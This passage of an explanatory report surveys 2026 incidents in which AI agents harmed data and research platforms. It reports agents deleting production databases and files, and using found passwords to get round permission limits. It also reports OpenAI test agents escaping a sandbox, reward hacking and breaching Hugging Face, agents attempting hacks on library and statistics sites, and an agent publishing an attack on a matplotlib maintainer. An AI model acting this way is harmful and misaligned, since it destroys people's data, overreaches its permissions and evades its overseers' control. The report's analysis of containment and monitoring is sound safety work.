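PocketOS was also fortunate, because when another customer lost a volume through the same API on 13 April and asked whether Railway could recover it, a Railway employee replied that such deletions were immediate and permanent (*Postgress volume lost*, 2026). The 48-hour delay protects only against deletion. After the change, a customer called denseflux reported in *Undo Agent wiped my production database in error* that an agent had mistakenly connected a new program to the live database, and the program had overwritten the data. The customer had no backup, and an automated reply from Railway said that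 it did not restore data in such cases.

### When the owner is watching

Closer supervision may not prevent such damage. Alexey Grigorev, who owns the online course platform DataTalks.Club, was at his computer throughout when Claude Code destroyed the platform on 26 February 2026. He describes the incident, as alexeyondata, in *How I Dropped Our Production Database*. He was using Terraform, a program that creates and removes cloud systems according to a file that lists what exists. Fortune (2026) traces the loss to a small mistake: when Grigorev set up a new laptop, he left this file on his old computer, so Terraform had no record of the existing systems and began to build duplicates.

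Grigorev stopped the agent and told it to delete only the duplicates. Meanwhile he fetched the old file, and the agent loaded it without his noticing. The agent then said it would use Terraform's "destroy" command, because this would be cleaner than deleting items one at a time. Grigorev thought this sounded logical and let it continue. But the list now included the live platform, so the command removed two and a half years of students' homework and projects, along with the automatic backups. Amazon, which hosted the platform, found a copy that Grigorev could not see and restored it 24 hours later.

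The agent had told Grigorev what it was about to do, and he had a chance to object, but he did not know that the list had changed. Zhong and colleagues find the same weakness in approval prompts generally, because a prompt shows the user a command but not how it will affect their files.

### Faster than a person can react

Once a harmful action has started, there may be no time to intervene. TechRadar's *'I broke something'* retells an example reported by a single Reddit user, who has since deleted the post, so its figures should be treated with caution. A developer asked Claude Code to repair software for analysing stock options, and told it to work on copies and leave the original files alone.

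One of the 11 repair jobs involved clearing out an old test folder that contained 614 "junctions", which look like ordinary Windows folders but point to files stored elsewhere, in this case the developer's live files. The clean-up followed the junctions and, in just over 100 seconds, deleted about 55,550 files, of which 48,218 were live. It also wrecked the project's history in Git, a program that keeps earlier versions of code, because that history was on the same computer.

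If the clean-up took 103 seconds, it deleted about 539 files a second on average. Someone who stopped it after one minute would already have lost about 32,000 files. Stopping it within five seconds, which is hardly realistic, would still have meant losing about 2,700. At PocketOS there was even less chance to intervene, because a single request deleted everything.

OpenAI has confirmed a similar error in its coding agent, Codex. Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI, quoted in Willison (2026), wrote that the model GPT-5.6 had sometimes deleted a user's home directory, the folder that holds their personal files, while trying to set up a temporary one. This happened mostly when users had given the agent full access and turned off the protections that confine it. The statement makes the Reddit story more plausible but doesn't confirm it.

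In February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, connected an agent running on OpenClaw to her main inbox. She asked it to suggest what to archive or delete and to do nothing until she said so. The agent had followed this instruction for weeks on a small test inbox, but on the real one it deleted more than 200 emails, according to TechBriefly (2026). Yue could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer that hosted it "like I was defusing a bomb", she wrote in a post quoted in another Fortune (2026) article.

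This documented case of an agent deleting part of a mailbox rests on Yue's own account. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only an attempt to delete her emails. It also includes her explanation that the agent's software had shortened the conversation to save space and lost the instruction to wait. Zhong and colleagues found the same cause in 28 of their 290 reports. They point out that a better model alone can't solve this problem, because the instruction is no longer in the text the model receives. A short trial can't reveal the problem either if the instruction disappears only when the inbox is large enough to fill the agent's working text.

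### How rare errors add up

An agent that almost never makes a harmful mistake can still be likely to make one soon if it does enough work. Suppose, purely for illustration, that an agent takes one harmful action per 10,000 tasks, and that a hospital group gives it 10,000 tasks a day. The chance that any one task passes without a harmful action is 0.9999. The chance that all 10,000 do is 0.9999 multiplied by itself 10,000 times, which is about 0.37. The chance of at least one harmful action that day is therefore:

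1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000 ≈ 0.63, or 63%

Over a week, the chance of a harmful action is above 99.9%. A much smaller organisation that gives the agent 100 tasks a day has only a 1% chance on any given day, but about a 97% chance over a year.

Nobody knows how often AI agents fail. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) contains 487 public records of events involving AI agents and similar systems. In 92 of them, something went wrong without an attacker, and 87 of those caused real harm. Kumar and colleagues warn that the registry can't be used to estimate failure rates because it doesn't count the tasks that went well.

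The calculation also assumes that errors are independent, which is probably wrong. Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026), in *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, gave small AI models the same database tasks three times each. In 94–96% of cases, repeating the task did not change whether the agent caused a permanent loss, so an agent that gets a task wrong once is likely to get it wrong again. If real errors cluster like this, the hospital group would have fewer bad days than the formula suggests, but several errors on each. The damage would still depend on the five conditions.

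### Are these just ordinary failures of backup and access?

Many people who work with computers would say that none of this is really about AI, because a live database needs a backup somewhere else and a token that can delete everything shouldn't be left in a file. Darren Guccione, who runs the security company Keeper Security, told ITPro that the PocketOS case was "an access control failure enabled by unconstrained autonomy". In the case of the 48,218 files, Reddit users blamed the developer for keeping no remote copy. Grigorev blames himself for his loss. Claude had advised him to keep his new project separate from the course platform, but he refused, to save perhaps $5–10 a month.

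The objection is largely right that good backups decide whether an error becomes a catastrophe. The best evidence comes from the other half of the study by Kaya and colleagues, which involved no AI. They used a script to make typical mistakes, such as deleting a table, in four common database systems. Without backups, 68 of 80 tests ended in the permanent loss of protected records. With the minimum backup that each system's maker recommends, none did. They also note that a copy the agent could not reach saved the data in both the DataTalks.Club and PocketOS cases. The tests were generous to backups, because the researchers made each one just before the mistake. Restoring an older backup loses any changes made since, which for PocketOS would have been three months of bookings.

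Kaya and colleagues let small models work on databases with either the default permissions or the narrower ones that the makers recommend. In PostgreSQL, a widely used database system, the agents permanently destroyed original records in 4.9% of trials, and the narrower permissions made no difference. An agent whose job includes deleting records can delete the wrong ones. About half of these losses followed an instruction that the researchers had hidden in the data, so they were closer to attacks, but the rest were closer to errors.

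Agents also respond to a refusal in ways most employees would not. When the narrower permissions stopped an agent from emptying or removing a whole table, it sometimes deleted rows from that table instead. The researchers had left an administrator's password in one of the tables, and agents used it in 24 of the 106 trials in which they found it. Only two of the four main models did so, and all four were far smaller than the models behind Cursor or Claude Code, so the rate may be quite different for commercial products. But the agent at PocketOS did much the same thing with a token. A forgotten password in an old file becomes more dangerous when software that can search files quickly is looking for a way around a restriction.

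Some harm also can't be undone with a backup. An agent can't take back an email that someone has read or, as Zhong and colleagues point out, a password it has leaked. And a backup helps only if somebody knows there is something to restore. At Cincinnati it took three days for anyone to notice, even with a second agent checking.

"Bad practice" also does not specify whose practice was bad. PocketOS kept a powerful token in a file, but Railway had made it easy to create such a token without realising how powerful it was. Railway's API also let programs delete data instantly, which its website did not allow. Railway's decision to change the API suggests it accepted some responsibility.

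## Research platforms disrupted by outside agents

At PocketOS and DataTalks.Club, the owner of the damaged data had chosen to use the agent and could have limited what it was able to do. A library or data portal visited by someone else's agents did not choose them and can't see their instructions, narrow their permissions or interrupt their work. It controls only its own servers and often can't tell who is sending the requests.

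Outside agents can harm a research platform through overload, unauthorised change or intrusion. In an overload, they send more requests than the servers can handle, which slows or blocks everyone else. In an unauthorised change, they add or alter material without the permission the site's rules require. In an intrusion, they get into systems or data that the owner has closed to them. Agents need no special access to overload an open repository, because anyone can read it and enough permitted requests can overwhelm its servers.

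### Wikimedia

In October 2026 the Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that hosts Wikipedia, reported on its search for traces of OpenAI's agents on its platforms. It found heavy traffic and unauthorised edits, but no evidence that agents had compromised its systems or data.

The agents made millions of automated requests and crawled millions of pages, mainly on Wikidata, a free database of facts, and Wikimedia Commons, a collection of images and other media. They also sent hundreds of thousands of queries to the Wikidata Query Service, which searches that database. A single query can make the server look through many records, so it may take far more computing than opening a page. The Wikimedia Foundation says this traffic may have contributed to a partial outage of the query service in May.

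The cause of the outage is uncertain because other bots were already straining the same servers. The Foundation reported in 2025 that bots had increased its bandwidth use by 50% since 2024 and accounted for 65% of its most resource-consuming traffic. Its report does not state how much of the load came from OpenAI's agents in the hours before the service failed, and without that figure the Foundation cannot show that they caused the outage.

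The edits did little visible harm. Almost all were tests in "sandbox" areas, where editors practise, and none appeared on pages that general readers see. A few changed the settings of a citation tool, and the Foundation thinks these may have been malicious. Some agents also tried and failed to compromise a public note-taking tool that the Foundation hosts, and others used it to keep notes on their tasks. Wikipedia allows bots to edit if their operators disclose them and the volunteer community approves, but nobody had asked for approval.

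The Foundation states as fact that it found OpenAI agents on its platforms, but for each activity it says only that it believes OpenAI operated the agents. It doesn't explain how it identified them. It says tracing them is difficult, and asks AI companies to make their agents easy for website owners to recognise.

Similar incidents have affected smaller sites. Fortune (2026) reports that agents requested a single news page at Vanderbilt University tens of thousands of times, which left their queries about FBI crime data and one user's access key in a public log. They also made close to 30 edits to a high school teacher's chemistry wiki, leaving links to help each other with their tasks. That many edits would be trivial for Wikipedia, but a teacher who runs a wiki alone has to find and remove them without a security team. The Express Tribune's *Open AI's rogue agents used more sites than known*,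 a Reuters report, describes unauthorised messages on more than ten other websites as closer to spam than to hacking.

### Libraries and public statistics

Some agents went further when a site didn't provide what they were looking for. The main evidence comes from Transluce, an AI research laboratory, and its collaborators. In *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net* (2026), Cable, Chiu and colleagues examined the public records of a website-scanning service that agents had used to reach other sites indirectly. A week later, in *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (2026), they added records from Arquivo.pt, a Portuguese web archive that agents had used in much the same way. Arquivo.pt is research infrastructure, and the agents' traffic through it had nothing to do with preserving web pages.

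*OpenAI agents tried to bruteforce a UN website's API fields* (Rowan H-J, 2026) then used the first set of records to study requests to UNCTADstat, the statistics site of the UN's trade and development body. Rowan H-J is a member of the Swarmchasers, the group that discovered the agents on Tencent's cloud. The table's counts for New Mexico and Data USA come from Mint's *OpenAI rogue agents targeted govt and varsity websites in US, Australia*.

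| Site | Dates in 2026 | Recorded activity | Known outcome | Link to OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of New Mexico digital library | 25–26 May | Seven hacking attempts | No sign of success | Researchers drew no direct link, but OpenAI contacted the university |
| Data USA, a public statistics service | 28 May | 12 hacking attempts | No sign of success | Strong: activity matches agents that OpenAI confirmed as its own |
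| US Department of Education civil rights data | 17 June | More than 200,000 requests, including a basic hacking attempt | The attempt failed, and the department saw no effect on its services | Suggestive: more than 10,000 requests carried a tag beginning "oai" |
| Library and Archives Canada | 28 May and 9 June | 899 requests, 13 of them hacking attempts | No indication of a breach | Weak: similar methods, but no confident attribution |
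| UNCTADstat | 13 April to 19 June | More than 16,500 scans | Agents got round a restriction, but nobody has confirmed a breach | "Highly likely", according to Rowan H-J |

In New Mexico, the agents were looking for an old photograph of a tuberculosis treatment centre, and in Canada they were looking for divorce records from 1905 to 1911. Cable and colleagues stress that these tasks were unrelated to computer security, and that the agents tried hacking only after ordinary methods failed.

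Many of the requests to the US Department of Education seem to have come from agents attempting one question in a public test of web research. The question was which of four states had the most school counsellors relative to the number of students reported as victims of race-related harassment. Answering it requires only eight figures, two for each state. The number of requests was probably so large because many agents attempted the same question, as often happens when a company trains or tests a model.

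Even so, 200,000 requests spread evenly over a day would be just over two a second, which many public websites can handle. The UNCTADstat scans averaged about 240 a day, although Rowan H-J found that the agents learned to extract more data from each scan. Large totals like these are weak evidence of harm unless someone also measures the effect on the service.

The evidence that no attack succeeded varies in quality. Cable and colleagues warn that the public records are incomplete, so they can't rule out successful attempts by other routes. The University of New Mexico's investigation is more reassuring because it drew on the university's systems and included the company that hosts the collection. It found no evidence that anything had been compromised, according to KANW's *New Mexico AG Torrez urges Congress for AI regulation* (2026). The Canadian Press' *AI agent attempted to hack Library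 and Archives Canada* (2026) reports that Canada's cyber security centre also said it had seen no indication that agents had breached any systems.

The UNCTADstat case is harder to classify. TechRadar's *OpenAI agents allegedly scanned a UN data hub over 16,000 times* notes that the agents wanted public information and used publicly exposed access keys, so nobody has deemed the activity a hack. Still, getting round a restriction goes beyond ordinary reading, even when the data behind it is public. Fakti's *OpenAI AI agents bombarded UN website with 16,000 queries* reports no confirmation of stolen data or a breach of UN systems.

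Some public accounts describe OpenAI's role with more certainty than the researchers did. KANW attributes the New Mexico attempt to an OpenAI program, and the state's attorney general cited it in a letter to Congress. But Cable and colleagues directly link only two of the three targets in their first report, Data USA and an Australian health statistics site, to agents that OpenAI has acknowledged. OpenAI's contact with the university makes the company's involvement more likely but is not quite an admission.

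The evidence linking the scans to OpenAI's agents is stronger for UNCTADstat. Forty minutes after one burst of scans, someone created a wiki page listing the exact addresses that the scans had used. Of the 54 internet addresses behind that page and related activity, 45 had also been used to make edits in a wiki campaign that OpenAI has confirmed its agents carried out. Some requests also carried labels such as "CHATGPTTEST1", but these are weaker evidence than the shared internet addresses because anyone can type a label. OpenAI told The Wall Street Journal that it was reviewing the findings and had offered the UN a briefing.

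### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a website where researchers and companies share AI models, datasets and small applications. It was the most serious intrusion into a research platform that OpenAI has acknowledged. The test, ExploitGym, requires agents to find and exploit weaknesses in software, and OpenAI had reduced the models' usual safeguards to measure what they could do. The agents got out of a test environment that should have kept them off the open internet, then targeted Hugging Face because they guessed it might hold the solutions to the test.

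Hugging Face could see that an AI agent was attacking it, but not whose agent it was. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, the company said it still didn't know which model was behind the intrusion. It published a fuller account, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on 27 July. The company's summary, quoted by the security writer Schneier (2026) in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, most of which did not advance the attack.

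That account, together with OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and Recorded Future's *The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure*, shows that the agents obtained:

- administrator access to internal and production systems
- some of the company's source code
- credentials for databases, cloud services and the company's messaging platform
- five customer datasets, apparently connected with ExploitGym or a related test
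- technical records of searches on the dataset server

Hugging Face found no sign that the agents had altered the models, datasets or applications it offers to the public, and it verified that its published software was clean. The agents were looking for test answers and had little reason to change anything that other people used. With administrator access, they might have been able to make such changes, and an altered model could have reached everyone who downloaded it.

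OpenAI says some of its agents copied private test data from Hugging Face into a public dataset. If the data included solutions, the test may become less useful, because future models could learn the answers instead of solving the problems.

#### Detection and recovery

Hugging Face detected the intrusion using a language model that separates real threats from noise in the company's security alerts. Several alerts together revealed the breach. By then an agent had been inside the company's systems for about two and a half days, according to the Washington Examiner's *Hugging Face says OpenAI agent was in system days before attack* (2026). Much of the activity took place over a weekend. The company has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches staff within minutes on any day, which suggests that the weekend had slowed its response.

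Hugging Face staff tried to use leading commercial models to analyse the attack, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests because the material looked like an attempt to carry out an attack. The company instead ran GLM-5.2, which anyone can download, on its own computers. It completed the analysis in hours rather than the usual days, without sending the stolen credentials outside its systems. A university library would probably struggle to do the same, since few libraries have the staff or hardware to run such a model.

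Besides closing the security holes, Hugging Face revoked the affected credentials, began replacing others as a precaution, brought in outside investigators and advised its users to replace their own access tokens. It also rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure from clean copies, according to Red Sky Alliance's *Rebuilding Hugging Face*, which cites the Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026). The agents had scattered code from the test across the company's systems, and staff couldn't always distinguish it from code that would hide an intruder, so they rebuilt any system they had doubts about.

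OpenAI's own security alert came only on 19 July, six days after the last action in Hugging Face's reconstruction of the intrusion. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) recounts that when OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials, it learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them because the attacker had used them. By then, Hugging Face had stopped the intrusion without OpenAI's help, as OpenAI (2026) acknowledged in its first public statement.

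Even a well-equipped victim can observe only part of such an incident. eWeek's *Hugging Face Seeks OpenAI Agent Traces and $100M* notes that the affected platform has a record of what reached its own systems, while the agents' operator has a fuller one. Hugging Face asked OpenAI to release the agents' records and provide $100 million in computing power for cyber defence. OpenAI had not publicly agreed to either when eWeek reported the request.

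Other platforms and companies have had similar incidents. According to Cable and colleagues, RubyGems, a registry of reusable code, was hacked between 5 May and 18 June. Anthropic has disclosed that its models gained unauthorised access to three other organisations' systems, Tuquero (2026) reports in *AI agents are hacking systems without any input from humans*. The Decoder reports that METR, which evaluates AI models, has documented dozens more cases of agents acting against their developers' or users' intentions across all the major AI companies. Many of these cases may have affected nobody outside the company concerned.

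### Misaligned models or poor containment?

OpenAI and its critics agree on most of the facts about the Hugging Face incident but emphasise different causes. OpenAI attributes much of the incident to misalignment, meaning that the models acted against the goals of the tasks it had given them. It identifies four patterns: specification gaming (which it calls reward hacking), persistence on tasks that seemed impossible, unauthorised communication, and adopting goals from other agents.

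Agents were apparently much more likely to cheat when they could find no legitimate solution to a task. Of the 898 tasks in ExploitGym, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model before the incident. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on an improvised message board during the breach. OpenAI also found that complicated forms of cheating were rewarded, and became more common, during a training run that helped produce the main model involved.

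The agents' written reasoning also supports this conclusion. One agent noted that it shouldn't harm real infrastructure without authorisation, then carried on after another agent posted "GO" on the message board. Others read the board and refused to take part. This reasoning is better evidence than an explanation an agent gives afterwards, because the model produced it before acting, but it may not reflect everything that influenced the decision.

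Recorded Future, a security company, thinks the greater concern is how OpenAI ran the test. It accepts that OpenAI may have needed to remove some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities, but argues that this made strict isolation, separate credentials, live monitoring and automatic shutdown even more necessary. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* likewise finds that the remedies are familiar, such as least privilege and short-lived credentials. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, told Fortune (2026) that he was "not really sure" why any leading laboratory wouldn't monitor its agents' logs constantly.

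OpenAI's own findings support these critics. The company had a system for monitoring its models' reasoning but did not run it on these tests. It later applied the current version to the records and concluded that the system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. In late May, one of its teams had also seen agents using the message board and reaching the internet, but the people who handled a related security incident in early July did not know how significant this was.

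Poor containment is therefore the better-established reason the agents' behaviour harmed Hugging Face, but it doesn't explain why they tried to break in. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told Tuquero that such an agent is essentially no different from a chess program, "just a program pursuing its objectives". If so, stronger barriers will stop some attempts, but agents will keep looking for gaps as long as their training rewards them for reaching an answer by any route.

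OpenAI found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when it added the instructions and surrounding software that ChatGPT normally uses. The behaviour evidently depends heavily on the set-up, which supports the critics. But the result doesn't show how much of the drop came from barriers around the model and how much from instructions that influence what it tries to do. A hundredfold reduction may also leave a real risk, since rare errors add up over many runs.

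A better test would change one thing at a time. Researchers could put the same model behind stronger barriers, leave its instructions unchanged, and count both attempted and successful break-ins. If the attempts continued at the same rate, the barriers would be preventing harm without changing the model's behaviour. Researchers could also keep the barriers the same and compare models with different training. OpenAI says it is now training models to stop safely or ask for help when a task is impossible. If those models made far fewer attempts under the same conditions, that would be strong evidence that training was a major cause of the behaviour.

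The library and statistics cases could help too, because nobody had asked those agents to hack anything. Cable and colleagues found that the agents' methods grew more aggressive between November 2025 and June 2026. This is consistent with the agents having learned the behaviour in training, but Cable and colleagues say it is not proof. Records from inside the company would show what instructions and safeguards the agents had, and whether the system rewarded answers they obtained by getting round a restriction.

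Outsiders have so far seen little of this material. Two METR staff and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent a total of six days at OpenAI for *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). The investigation covers 26 June to 13 July, so it leaves out the attempts on New Mexico, Data USA and the other public sites, which all came earlier. According to The Decoder, METR wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and to allow deeper investigation of what drove the agents in the most serious ones.

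## Preprints, peer review and open-source code under automated submission

When agents strained the Wikimedia Foundation's servers, computing power ran short. Research communication also depends on people having time to read, so it can fail while every computer works normally. A website can store a million weak papers cheaply, but someone, often an unpaid volunteer, has to decide whether each one belongs there. AI has made papers, code changes and emails much quicker to write, but people still need about as long to judge them.

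### From submission to citation

Until recently, the work of writing a paper limited how many anyone could submit to arXiv, the main preprint server for physics, mathematics and computer science. In CERN Courier's *At the bend in the curve* (2026), arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, explains that the site also relied on "reputational risk", because researchers who often posted bad work became known for it. An AI agent has no career to damage, although the person whose account it uses may have one.

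A volunteer moderator then checks that the paper is real research and in the right category. The moderator usually lets an established author's paper through after glancing at the title and abstract, but looks more closely at papers from new authors. A glance is less reliable now that AI can produce polished papers that are full of citations but meaningless. Data & Society, a research institute, reports that moderators often can't spot these without careful reading.

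Many papers go on to a journal or conference, where other experts review them in detail, usually for no pay. Reviewers can catch false results, but a tired reviewer may miss them or hand the job to a chatbot. Physicists often read a paper on arXiv before any reviewer has seen it, so the moderator's brief check may be the only one before other people use the work.

False content can spread further through citation. ScienceAlert's *'AI Slop' Is Flooding Science Publishing* (2026) points out that AI-written papers often cite works that do not exist. A later author may copy such a reference without looking it up. Correct papers can also waste people's time, and Sigurðsson expects AI to produce many that nobody cares about.

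### arXiv's record month

arXiv received 40,363 submissions in September 2026, the most in any month since it began in 1991, as Boboris reported in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (2026). The figure was 20,569 in September 2024 and 9,869 in September 2016, so submissions took eight years to double and then only two to double again. Data & Society puts September 2025 at about 26,000, which means that nearly three-quarters of the latest increase came within a year.

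The September submissions also generated almost 9,000 support tickets, or requests for help from staff and moderators. arXiv had about 30,000 in all of 2023. If arXiv counted tickets the same way in both years, the monthly number has more than tripled and has grown faster than submissions.

arXiv had 205 moderators in 2023. If it still has about that many, the average load in September was:

40,363 submissions ÷ 30 days ÷ 205 moderators ≈ 6.6 papers per moderator per day

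Two years earlier, the average would have been 3.3. Both figures are low compared with the 10 to 15 abstracts a day that moderators used to skim, according to Data & Society. But the work is spread unevenly. Submissions to the artificial intelligence category grew more than sixfold in two years, The Insider (2026) reports, so its moderators probably have far more to read than most.

A moderator's workload also depends on how long each paper takes to check. Suppose, for illustration, that a moderator checks seven papers a day at one minute each, which takes seven minutes. If two of those papers now need 15 minutes of careful reading, the daily total rises to 35 minutes, five times as long, with no increase in submissions.

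Other authors face delays as a result. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, said in a statement quoted by Gault (2026) that good papers can wait days or weeks. Smaller servers have the same problem. engrXiv, which hosts engineering preprints, reported that its moderators were declining roughly half of submissions after an influx of papers that sounded plausibly technical but made little sense (engrXiv, 2025).

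### People using AI, or agents alone?

Most of this growth comes from people using AI, not from agents that submit papers unaided. Gault describes researchers who use language models to analyse data, write code, plan parts of experiments and sometimes write the paper. Gizmodo reports that arXiv's founder, Paul Ginsparg, worked on an analysis that found authors who appeared to use AI posted 33% more papers than those who didn't. Some of that gap may exist because productive authors adopt new tools sooner.

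Nobody seems to know how many papers agents submit by themselves. arXiv does not allow authors to list an AI model as a co-author and holds the named authors responsible for everything in a paper. So if an agent wrote a paper and uploaded it through its owner's account, the paper would list a human author and look like any other.

Woit (2026), in *Looks Like it is Happening…*, counted papers in arXiv's section on theoretical high-energy physics to check whether AI-written papers had begun to flood it. His first count was 1,137 papers for January 2026, against 659 a year earlier. A reader pointed out that the search might be using the date of each paper's latest revision. The numbers by original submission date were 617 and 544, a rise of 13%. This rise doesn't show who or what wrote the extra papers, and the count predates the September record by several months.

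The evidence that agents could do this is stronger than the evidence that they are doing it. *The AI Scientist-v2* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that wrote complete papers, three of which the team submitted to a workshop at a major AI conference with the organisers' agreement. One scored high enough for acceptance, and the team withdrew it as planned. But people chose which papers to send, and workshops usually have lower standards than the main conference.

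### The October limit

Since 1 October 2026, arXiv has limited each person to two submissions per calendar month. Nobody may have more than three papers under consideration at once, a rule that The Insider dates to 2024. Rejected papers count towards the monthly limit, because they take up moderators' time too. A paper with several authors counts only against the one who uploads it.

arXiv had already tightened its rules three times in a year:

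- In late 2025, it stopped accepting review articles and position papers in computer science unless they had already passed peer review.
- In January 2026, it began to require new authors to get an endorsement from an existing one. An academic email address had previously been enough.
- In May, it announced a one-year ban for authors who submit AI output they clearly haven't checked.

Sigurðsson told CERN Courier (2026) that the evidence for a ban has to be "incontrovertible", such as references to papers that don't exist or a leftover remark from a chatbot. Maruccia (2026) reports that authors can appeal, but that those who serve a ban must publish in a reputable peer-reviewed venue before they can return. ScienceAlert objects that the ban covers everyone named on a paper, which is harsh when one of a hundred authors added a fake reference.

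The ban deals with obvious carelessness, but most weak papers contain no proof of it. The main attraction of a monthly limit is that it needs no such proof, because a computer can apply it without anyone judging whether AI wrote a paper. Dietterich appeals to fairness, saying that a fairly small proportion of authors submit many poor papers and take up a disproportionate share of the moderators' time.

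The biologist Prachee Avasthi (2026) argues, by contrast, that if a few authors cause the problem, arXiv should target them. She says the limit instead restricts a laboratory that has finished three papers after two years of work, or a student who wants to post several thesis chapters. A single rejection uses up half of an author's monthly allowance, which she says may discourage people from submitting anything unusual. Meanwhile, a "paper mill", a business that produces fake research for sale, can rotate the people who upload its papers. The astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to rotate submitters too. Avasthi discloses that she had Claude organise her complaints into a draft, which she then revised.

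The endorsement rule narrows the loophole but doesn't close it, since a paper mill now needs an endorsement for every new account. Large collaborations can easily get around the limit, but they are probably not the authors Dietterich has in mind. A small laboratory with three finished papers can also divide the uploads among its members. Independent researchers who work alone can't, so they may lose the most.

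Avasthi would rather have authors attach the data, code and version history behind their work, and have AI check whether the results follow from them. Papers with good records would pass quickly. This could work well in experimental fields but would help less with mathematical proofs, which have no raw data. Agents may also get better at producing convincing records of work that nobody did.

The limit seems reasonable as a temporary measure. Boboris calls it a stopgap while arXiv improves its tools and procedures. But Avasthi notes that arXiv has given no criteria for lifting it, and stopgaps can last a long time. To judge whether the limit works, outsiders would need to know how far delays and support tickets fall, and how many authors with good papers reach the limit.

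### The STOC experiment

The program committee of STOC 2027, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, argues in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. The conference's experimental rules therefore ask authors to show that they understand their work.

| | arXiv | STOC 2027 |
|---|---|---|
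| Limit | Two submissions a month | Five submissions for the conference |
| Who it applies to | The person who uploads the paper | Every author |
| Extra requirement | New authors need an endorsement | An author explains the work on video |
| Publicity | Papers become public after moderation | Submissions are public and carry the authors' names |
| Use of AI | Allowed if authors disclose it | Allowed for authors and reviewers |

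STOC's limit closes the loophole that Avasthi and telescoper describe, because it applies no matter who uploads the paper. The video takes an author an hour or two to make, but reviewers can skip it unless they have doubts. The rules also restore some of the reputational risk that Sigurðsson describes, because anyone can see a bad submission and who wrote it.

Submissions still rose under these rules. The conference's public list showed 1,665 in November 2026, about twice as many as at recent meetings, though there might have been even more without the rules. arXiv would probably struggle to copy the video requirement. At ten minutes each, one month's videos would total more than 6,700 hours, and unlike a conference, arXiv doesn't have a reviewer for each paper.

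### Agents as reviewers

If AI increases the number of papers, it might also help review them. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) reports the best test so far, at ICLR 2025, a large AI conference. The researchers randomly chose which of more than 20,000 reviews would get comments from an AI agent. The agent looked for vague criticism, apparent misunderstandings and unprofessional remarks, and sent suggestions privately to the reviewer. About 27% of reviewers who received suggestions revised their reviews, and in blind comparisons people tended to prefer the revised versions.

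This result is encouraging for review quality, but the advice does little to relieve the shortage of reviewers' time. Reviewers still had to read the paper and write the review, and those who took the advice did extra work. An agent that replaced the reviewer would save more time, but an author could then hide instructions to it in the manuscript, a form of prompt injection. The study can't show whether the conference accepted better papers.

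### The matplotlib case

Volunteers known as maintainers also review proposed changes to much of the free software that scientists rely on, and accept or reject each one. PC Gamer reports that the maintainers of matplotlib, a widely used charting library, were already dealing with a flood of AI-written code, some of it pasted in by people and some submitted by agents on their own.

In February 2026, an account called crabby-rathbun proposed a small change to make matplotlib faster. The change answered a request labelled "Good first issue", meaning that it suited newcomers, and the project had reserved this request for human contributors. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, closed the proposal, and the agent behind the account responded with a link to a blog post attacking him (Willison, 2026). The agent appeared to run on OpenClaw, the same free software as the agents that Shapira and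 colleagues studied.

The Decoder reports that the agent had researched his background before writing the post. According to 404 Media, the agent accused him of "gatekeeping" and wrote that he had decided "AI agents aren't welcome contributors".

The agent's owner later contacted Shambaugh anonymously, and Shambaugh published the explanation on his blog. The owner described the project as a social experiment to test whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. By this account, the owner supervised the agent very little, did not tell it to attack Shambaugh and did not read the post before it appeared. The file that set the agent's personality contained the instruction "Don't stand down" and text encouraging it to push back against people.

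The owner's story is plausible given the personality file, and agents can clearly write and publish a blog post. But an owner who had ordered the attack would have good reason to blame the software. 404 Media also warns that people often exaggerate what agents do, and that Moltbook, a social network for agents, contained a lot of human activity posing as AI.

If the story is true, the attack was unexpected behaviour, because the owner had not authorised it. But it was not very hard to foresee, since the owner had given an agent a combative general instruction and sent it into a setting where rejection is routine. At the University of Cincinnati, Helix's general instruction to be resourceful may also have encouraged it to go too far. The people Helix worked for could tell it to stop, but Shambaugh did not know whom to ask to stop the agent.

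The documented harm was modest, consisting of a public attack on one volunteer and the time he spent answering it. Shambaugh fears that such posts could do more damage elsewhere, for example if an employer found one while deciding whom to hire, but that remains a projection. False content also spread through news coverage. The technology site Ars Technica published an article about the case, then withdrew it because it contained quotations made up by AI, according to 404 Media.

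A larger worry is that if refusing a contribution regularly leads to a fight, some volunteers might accept weak code to avoid trouble, and others might quit. Actuarial Review, a magazine for actuaries, raises the prospect of agents entering the profession's own volunteer work, which includes running its exams.

### Unsolicited email

Agents also write to researchers directly. On 25 December 2025, an agent emailed Rob Pike, a computer scientist who helped create the programming language Go, to thank him for his work. Pike had not asked for the message and responded furiously. The agent belonged to AI Village, a public experiment in which several agents pursue goals together, and the organisers had asked the agents to carry out random acts of kindness.

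Earlier in the experiment, agents had sent about 300 emails to charities and games journalists in two weeks. The organisers reported that most of the emails contained errors or made-up information, but many never reached anyone because the agents had also invented most of the addresses. After Pike complained, the organisers told the agents not to send unsolicited email.

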